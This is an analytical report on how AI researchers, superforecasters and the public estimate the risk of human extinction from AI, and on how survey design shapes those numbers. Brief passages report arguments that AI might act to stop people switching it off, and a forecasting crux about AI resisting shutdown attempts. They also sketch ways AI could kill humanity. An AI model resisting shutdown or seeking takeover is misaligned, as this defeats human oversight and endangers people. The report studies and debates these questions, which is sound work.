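When the 2023 results came out, several researchers told Scientific American that the survey was biased towards alarm. The magazine's article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. He argued that, under that assumption, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion.

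That objection applies to the question about five long-run effects, but not to the three direct questions, which ask about future AI advances without assuming such machines. The question with the assumption also had the lowest mean of the four. Dietterich makes a stronger point when he says that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully before answering, and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees and considers the answers rough guesses, but she finds them useful because many people used to claim that nobody working on AI worried about extinction.

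Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey, complaining that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. The question about loss of control partly specifies a mechanism, and researchers gave higher probabilities in response to it than to the general question. A more specific question therefore wouldn't necessarily produce lower estimates, although a detailed scenario might.

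Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' money has come from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. AI Impacts adds that such funding is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money pays participants about $50 each. The funders' views are a reason to check the survey questions carefully, but they don't prove that the answers are wrong.

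Critics have also pointed out that only 149 of the 738 participants in the 2022 survey answered the general extinction question. Most of the others never saw it, because the software showed each question to a random part of the sample so that the survey could include more questions. People answered nearly every question they saw. A random 149 people can represent all 738, but not very precisely, since the margin of error for a share near 50% is about eight points. In 2023, 95% of participants answered one of the three wordings.

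Less worried researchers might have quit when they saw questions about extinction, which would skew the results toward worry. About 5% of those who started the 2023 survey didn't reach the end, and roughly another 5% skipped the final extinction question. Grace's team calculated that even if all of them were the least worried people in the survey, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

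### What a 15% response rate leaves open

The researchers who never started the survey are a bigger problem. In 2023, about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, and in the newest survey about 10% did. The team correctly argues that such rates are normal for very large surveys of specialists, but that doesn't show what the researchers who didn't take part think.

Suppose a team invites 2,000 researchers and 300 reply. Of these, 135 (45%) put the risk at 10% or more, a share close to the 2023 results. If none of the 1,700 who didn't reply would have given such a high answer, the share among all those invited would be 135 of 2,000, or about 7%. If all 1,700 would have, it would be 1,835 of 2,000, or about 92%. The replies alone are consistent with any share between those figures.

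The extremes are very unlikely. For the true share to be 25%, or 500 of the 2,000, worried researchers would have to be about two and a half times as likely to reply as the rest. The 135 who replied would be 27% of all the worried researchers, while the other 165 replies would come from 11% of the remaining 1,500.

A bias of that size is possible, but it would be larger than the differences in response rate that Grace's team measured between demographic groups. Women, for example, replied at about two thirds of the average rate. If less worried researchers replied at two thirds of the rate of worried ones, the true share in this example would be about 35% rather than 45%. That would be a substantial error, but 35% would still be far from a consensus that the risk is negligible.

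The team also tried to prevent such a bias. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and human extinction didn't come up until the third page of questions. The invitation named organisations connected with AI safety, which some recipients may have recognised, but when the team tried different logos in 2022, it got similar response rates.

The answers from researchers who had barely thought about advanced AI are the best evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. Only 10.3% of participants said the subject was a particular interest, so such enthusiasts were probably a small minority. But these answers can't account for sceptics who declined to take part, as Dietterich did. In 2024 Grace's team asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, and only 12 gave any. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent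 effects they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

AI Impacts suggests, based on an informal poll, that at most about 10% of the people who didn't reply stayed out for reasons related to their opinions. In the example above, that is 170 people. If all of them would have answered below 10%, and everyone else resembled those who replied, the true share would fall from 45% to about 41%. This supports the team's view that the effect is small, but an informal poll is weak evidence for the team's 10% estimate.

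Comparisons between questions are probably more reliable than any single number. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* pointed out that missing replies distort a comparison less when the same people answer both questions. The finding that researchers worry more about deepfakes than about badly aligned AI is therefore more reliable than the exact median estimate of extinction risk.

The UCL survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and says the UCL team doesn't report any attempt to measure who didn't respond. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of another team's survey, but a rate that low leaves more room for bias.

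### Hinton, LeCun and other well-known voices

News reports about AI and extinction often quote prominent individuals rather than surveys. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that it would be reasonable to put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at 10%, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* introduced the same remark as Hinton saying there is a 10% chance, which makes it sound more like a calculation.

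Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, but said the risk from present models is low. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two more estimates, from video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Paul Christiano
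 described a "meaningful risk", according to Semafor, but did not give a number.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Death of all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Death of all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction |
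| Median researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |

Hinton's 10% estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the median researcher's 10%, because his refers to everyone dying within ten years. The researchers' figure also covers disempowerment and has no deadline, so most of them would presumably give a lower number for the event Hinton described.

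The individual estimates do reflect how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, so LeCun is not alone. Irving's estimate is high but within the range, while Yampolskiy's is well outside it. But quoting only Yampolskiy and LeCun leaves out the many researchers who gave small but not negligible estimates.

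The people who speak publicly about extinction are not a random sample of experts. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety staff are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

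On the other hand, these people may know things that the average conference author doesn't. They work with the most advanced systems, and they gave their estimates in 2026, while the newest AI Impacts survey dates from 2024 and probably includes too few people like them. Their estimates may be higher because they have better information, because of the events of 2026, or because worried people choose to work on safety. A survey of all technical staff at the leading companies, including those who don't work on safety, would help separate these explanations.

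## Who gives the higher estimate when all groups answer the same question?

Pollsters have mostly asked the public and AI researchers different questions, so the results can't show which group thinks extinction more likely. The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median fell between the two, at 2%.

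### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of man-made pandemics, describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, so each side could work out its best arguments before it met the other. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the combined groups debated again and submitted new individual forecasts.

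Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true, but predictions about 2100 can't be checked for decades. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute instead asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who came closest. On AI extinction, a participant would have done well by predicting a median of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts, and badly by predicting 20% for both. Well-argued explanations also won prizes.

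Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced the population to below 5,000, so all but about one person in 1.6 million would have to die. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

### What each group answered

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the superforecasters' and experts' median estimates for three deadlines. The table also includes the graduates' answers and the estimates for extinction from any cause.

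| Group | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 1% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 6% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the AI extinction question, so recruiting a few different people could have changed the 3% noticeably. The 6% in the last column comes from experts in all fields.

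The experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in relative terms, about whether AI could kill everybody soon. The experts' median estimate was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. Their median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%, respectively. Dividing their extinction estimates by these figures suggests that superforecasters thought roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, and experts one in four. These fractions are only a rough guide, because medians don't combine exactly like this.

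Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction, but they still considered AI the most likely of the listed causes, at about five times the risk from nuclear war (0.074%). They thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe. The graduates gave both AI and nuclear war a 2% chance of causing extinction. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

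### How much people disagreed within each group

Individual forecasts differ enormously, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* collects 163 tournament forecasts of extinction from AI and converts each into an average yearly risk. Converting these back into a total risk by 2100, and leaving out answers of exactly zero, gives a range of about one in a million to 37% for the middle 90% of forecasts. The lowest nonzero forecast was around one in 100 billion and the highest about 92%.

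Much of this range reflects disagreement among people with the same credentials. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. So knowing whether someone is a superforecaster or an AI expert helps fairly little in predicting her estimate, even though the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight.

The difference between one in a million and one in 100 billion hardly affects a median, and may not mean much to the people who gave those answers. Disagreement among the higher estimates matters more. A forecaster who says 37% sees a serious risk of a disaster that could easily happen within her children's lifetime, while the median superforecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 1%.

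### Do the graduates stand for the public?

Most adults in Britain and the United States, where most of the graduates came from, have no degree. The graduates also spent much less time on their answers than the tournament's participants, who had months to read and argue. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from effort rather than opinion.

Other answers suggest that many graduates didn't think their numbers through. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams, the graduates' median year for human extinction was 2500, compared with 6261 for experts and 15,000 for superforecasters. But the graduates' median for the number of people still to be born was only 9 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in about 70 years, four centuries before the graduates' median year for extinction. Perhaps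 some of them gave a number close to the world's present population because they knew that figure.

Nobody asked the graduates for their reasons, so we can't tell whether their 2% reflects a fear of AI or general pessimism about the future. They gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from any cause, and they expected fewer Americans to be happy in 2100 (80%, compared with 87%). But they were less pessimistic about autocracy, expecting 60% of the world's people to live under it in 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 65.5%. Their estimate of extinction from AI also depended on how the question was asked, and was far lower when the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage.

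Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities in 2023 gave a much higher estimate. Their median answer was about a 15% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, although the most common answer was only about 1% (Rethink Priorities, 2024). These figures are compatible because the most common answer may come from only a small share of respondents.

Several differences between the surveys could explain why this median is seven times the graduates'. ChatGPT came out after the tournament ended, and by 2023 extinction from AI was in the news. People without degrees may also be less used to expressing small chances as percentages. And the graduates estimated the risk from several causes, so they may have divided a limited total among those causes. No experiment has separated these explanations. Timing can't explain the whole gap, because concern about extinction fell during 2023 in YouGov's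 polls, and AI researchers' median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023.

Whether the public gives higher estimates than the specialists therefore depends on which survey we use. In the tournament, the graduates gave lower estimates than the AI experts. The public's 15% in the Rethink Priorities survey is three times the AI researchers' 5%, but those two surveys asked different groups different questions.

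### Why superforecasters gave lower estimates

The tournament teams recorded their members' arguments. Sceptics doubted that AI could manage the logistics of killing everybody. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to put effort into hunting them down and might look for resources in space instead. People would also defend themselves, and AI could help them.

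The more worried participants replied that AI could do harm in many ways, including through engineered viruses, nuclear missiles and attacks on supply chains, and that it might need to succeed only once. They also thought it might act first to stop people from switching it off. These are largely the arguments of Bostrom and of Yudkowsky and Soares. They don't require AI to have ill intent, which some sceptics thought it would lack.

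The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world just as much. The 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

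Superforecasters still gave much lower estimates than experts when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen once AGI existed, rather than whether it would arrive. This comparison is rough, because only 21 to 23 experts answered and the later survey asked about human extinction without defining it or saying that AI had to cause it.

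### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that hardly anyone changed their mind during the tournament, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One said he had wanted to call the others to discuss their assumptions, and another remembered his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

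In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned participants, all domain experts, through the wider effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The two sides read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

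According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the concerned group's change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because GPT-4's release had made politicians and the public pay more attention to the danger.

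Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The institute then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. In its example, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event happens by 2030. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates still average 25%, but she expects to learn a good deal from the answer.

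The crux that would narrow the gap between the two sides most was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems, would find by 2030 that AI could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The two sides will therefore probably still disagree in 2030, even if they watch the same events until then.

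The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, when asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. Many sceptics evidently find it plausible that AI will go badly wrong for humanity, but expect this to take longer or to leave survivors.

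Much of the disagreement was about how fast things would change. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict the future.

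The institute deliberately picked participants with strongly opposed views, who may be harder to persuade than others. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore doesn't measure how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are. The debate does show that thoughtful people can study the same arguments for weeks and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Whose estimate deserves more trust?

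By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The graduates did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is like ranking third from the bottom in a class of 100.

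That is a good reason to give the graduates' 2% less weight, but individual specialists failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

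The experts therefore seem better guides to how fast AI improves. They could still be wrong about extinction, because AI could soon excel at mathematics without killing anyone. If the superforecasters corrected their forecasts of progress, their estimate of extinction risk would probably rise but stay below the experts'. In the survey after the tournament, their median was only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070.

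Among the tournament's participants, the institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so we can't use accuracy to decide whether to trust the high or low estimates of extinction more. Among the graduates, the more accurate forecasters tended to see less risk, but this may only mean that careless respondents gave high numbers to everything.

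The tournament's other measure of skill was how well participants predicted what others would say, and those who did best on it gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, but only five experts were in this group. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better at predicting the experts, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than skill at predicting the future.

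Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. These findings mainly suggest bias among the most worried participants, but the sceptics hardly changed their estimates either, so the same explanation could apply to them.

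The experts' median also depends on who agreed to take part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement hear a lot about extinction from AI, which may make them better informed, more credulous, or both. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and it's unclear whether the experts who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

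Neither the experts' estimate nor the superforecasters' is clearly more reliable. The experts have predicted AI progress more accurately, but the superforecasters are less likely to have taken up the subject because it worried them, and the two groups have been about equally accurate on short-term questions. The graduates' answer lies between the two estimates, but that is no reason to prefer it.

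### The public's broader outlook

A survey in Germany found the opposite order from the tournament. Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and his colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios from a list of 71, including AI tutoring students, making life-and-death decisions, and destroying humanity. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the public expressed deep concern about existential threats, whereas experts thought them highly unlikely.

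On average, experts rated the 71 scenarios as more likely, more beneficial and less risky than the public did. Expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgements about three times as strongly as perceived risks, while risks mattered more to the public. Both groups saw criminal use of AI as a serious danger.

Brauner's experts were mostly academics from Germany and the Netherlands, while many of the tournament's experts had some connection to effective altruism. This probably explains much of why one group was less worried than the public and the other was more worried. The time periods also differed. Brauner's participants judged what would happen within ten years, and they gave their ratings quickly and without much context. Most of the data come from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a major news story.

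Pew Research Center's paired survey, published in April 2025, found an even wider gap in the United States. Pew asked adults and AI experts about AI's overall effect on the country over the next 20 years, not about extinction. Among experts, 56% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the next 20 years in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect when surveyed in April and May 2026. The experts' answer is almost the same as in Pew's survey, but the public's is far more favourable.

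Opinion of AI in general hardly improved between the two surveys, so the sample is the more likely explanation. The panel's public members are mostly people who actively took part in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the American population, but weighting by age or education can't correct for an unusual willingness to fill in long questionnaires about AI. The panel's public members are still more like ordinary Americans than the tournament's graduates were.

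The public expects slower AI progress than experts and superforecasters do. The panel estimated when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

The public also expected AI to matter less. Panel members rated its likely importance by 2040 on a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the panel's survey on benefits, the public expected rapid AI progress to make less difference to deaths from tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria than experts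 did.

### What the 2026 panel expects to go wrong

In the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The public, which had the least favourable view of AI, gave the lowest estimate.

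Slower expected progress could explain this, since people who think AI will remain fairly weak have less reason to expect it to do great damage. The public may also tend to avoid very small and very large percentages. That could explain why the tournament's graduates gave a higher probability than superforecasters to extinction, which superforecasters thought very unlikely, and why the panel's public gave a lower probability to a harmful event that superforecasters thought likely. This remains a guess, however, because the two samples consisted of different people.

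Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next.

The panel had a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, but none about extinction itself. The institute's report gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the public would have given a higher estimate. Experts answered separately for a world where AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

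| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To turn these into a single estimate, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) points out that the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute later corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

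The panel's experts gave no single estimate, but they look less worried than the tournament's AI experts. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress, while the panel's experts gave 10% even with that assumption. If progress is slow, the panel's estimate is 2%, about the same as the superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022. The choice of experts is a better explanation for the panel's lower numbers than the state of the technology. The panel includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists, and AI had improved a great deal between the tournament and the panel's survey.

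Those experts agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the danger would grow large enough for AI to kill 800 million people. Some expected governments to pass protective laws after smaller disasters, long before that point.

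## How much do the numbers depend on how the question is asked?

The college graduates in the tournament's public survey gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people again in a different format, their median was 1 in 30 million. No difference between the public and the experts is nearly that large. In the tournament itself, the AI experts' median was only about eight times the superforecasters'.

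### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes the follow-up. The institute had recruited the graduates through Prolific. It showed them up to ten events with known odds, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

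| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 267. A government that believed the higher estimate would make AI safety one of its main concerns, but one that believed the lower estimate would give more attention to everyday accidents, such as falls from ladders.

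These are medians, so a few odd answers can't explain the drop. At least half of the people who filled in the X for AI must have written 30 million or more.

There are also reasons to doubt that the lower number is what people really think. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' figure for extinction from any cause, 1 in 15 million, is about 650 times lower. It also fits badly with their median year for human extinction, which was 2500. If that means an even chance of extinction by 2500, and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 is about 11%. The graduates' answers to three questions about much the same thing therefore imply chances of 11%, 5% and almost zero.

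### Anchors, percentages and tiny chances

The examples may have acted as anchors, since someone who has just read several very small numbers is likely to write a very small number. Karger's team tested this by removing the rarest events from the examples, and several people then chose the lowest odds that remained. Karger wasn't sure whether these people had no idea of the size of the risk or were using the bottom of whatever scale they got to say that the risk was very low.

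Asking for percentages may also push answers up. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and they see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries. To many people, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, but the equivalent 1 in 1,000 chance sounds alarming.

Or people may be unable to express tiny chances in any format without help. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who was asked on a New York Times podcast, while chair of the Federal Trade Commission, to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction. As Karger recalls it, she said that she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%, by which she seems to have meant "probably not".

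The "1 in X" format can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take the larger number for the larger risk, and so think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A frightened respondent who made this mistake would have written a very large X. The format also can't express a chance of zero. In the tournament, which allowed that answer, seven of the 163 people who estimated the risk of extinction from AI answered zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*.

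The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its experiment can't separate anchoring from the effect of percentages. Adding two more groups would separate them.

| What respondents see | Expected answers if the examples are anchors | Expected answers if percentages push answers up |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, no examples (done) | High | High |
| Percentages, with rare events as examples | Low | High |
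| "1 in X", no examples | High | Low |
| "1 in X", with rare events as examples (done) | Low | Low |

The researchers would also need to ask questions with known answers to find out whether people can express tiny chances at all. If a respondent gives 2% for both the lifetime risk of death by lightning and the risk from AI, her answer about AI probably just means "very unlikely".

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the true answer was around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger stressed that nobody knows whether examples help on average.

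### Would experts change their answers too?

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or AI experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could matter a great deal. If the experts' answers fell by a factor of 1,000, their median would drop from 3% to 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

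The tournament's materials may have raised people's estimates. The background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median before any debate was 6%. One participant suspected that people treated 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, as the pessimist's number and didn't want to go above it. But the superforecasters had the same notes and started at 0.5%, so the notes can't have influenced them much.

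Experts in other fields have also had trouble with question formats, even on subjects they know well. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking medical experts for probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. When they had to mark several estimates on one line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks so that they looked neat. When they had to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics, they found it close to impossible, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands.

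Superforecasters earned their reputation on a different sort of question. One example from the American government's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015, given in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Some evidence suggests that good forecasters can handle smaller probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied how precise forecasts need to be, found that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. But his example of a difference that matters was 5% against 2%, and both are far larger than one in a million. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) defends research on superforecasting against the charge that it is a "masquerade", but acknowledges that it is unclear how far its methods can improve judgements of rare, high-impact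 events.

### Research on very small probabilities

Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that a tournament on extinction would not get the data it needed unless its questions gave people a reliable way to express very small chances. They recommended that forecasters first practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. The tournament used the standard approach instead, and Karger admits that it "largely papered over" how best to ask.

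*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) explains that people usually ignore a very unlikely event, but overestimate its likelihood when asked to think about it. Asking therefore changes what the researcher wants to measure. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny chances, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It also wanted to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A commenter, Stan Pinsent, suggested having people first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

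Ordinary forecasting scores are of little use here. A common one squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 1 in 30 million scores practically 0, so the two forecasters look almost equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute says that a simple rule of predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Telling the two forecasters apart requires many events. Out of 150 independent events, about three should occur if each has a 2% chance, and almost certainly none will if each has a 1 in 30 million chance.

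This is why Karger likes questions about lightning and falling fridges, for which death statistics already exist. In 2024 his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. The institute doesn't appear to have published the results. Even a clear result might not apply to questions about extinction by AI, which, as noted in Rodriguez and Harris's interview, has no base rate as lightning deaths do.

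### Concern is not likelihood

YouGov has long asked people how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Critics of this wording point out that respondents may say how concerned they are given how likely they think it is, or how bad it would be if it happened.

A poll that asks how concerned people are does not measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, and can even rank them in the opposite order. For example, a woman who thinks the chance is one in a million might answer "very concerned" because she finds the idea so horrible, while her neighbour, who thinks the chance is 20%, might answer "not very concerned" because he expects to be dead by then.

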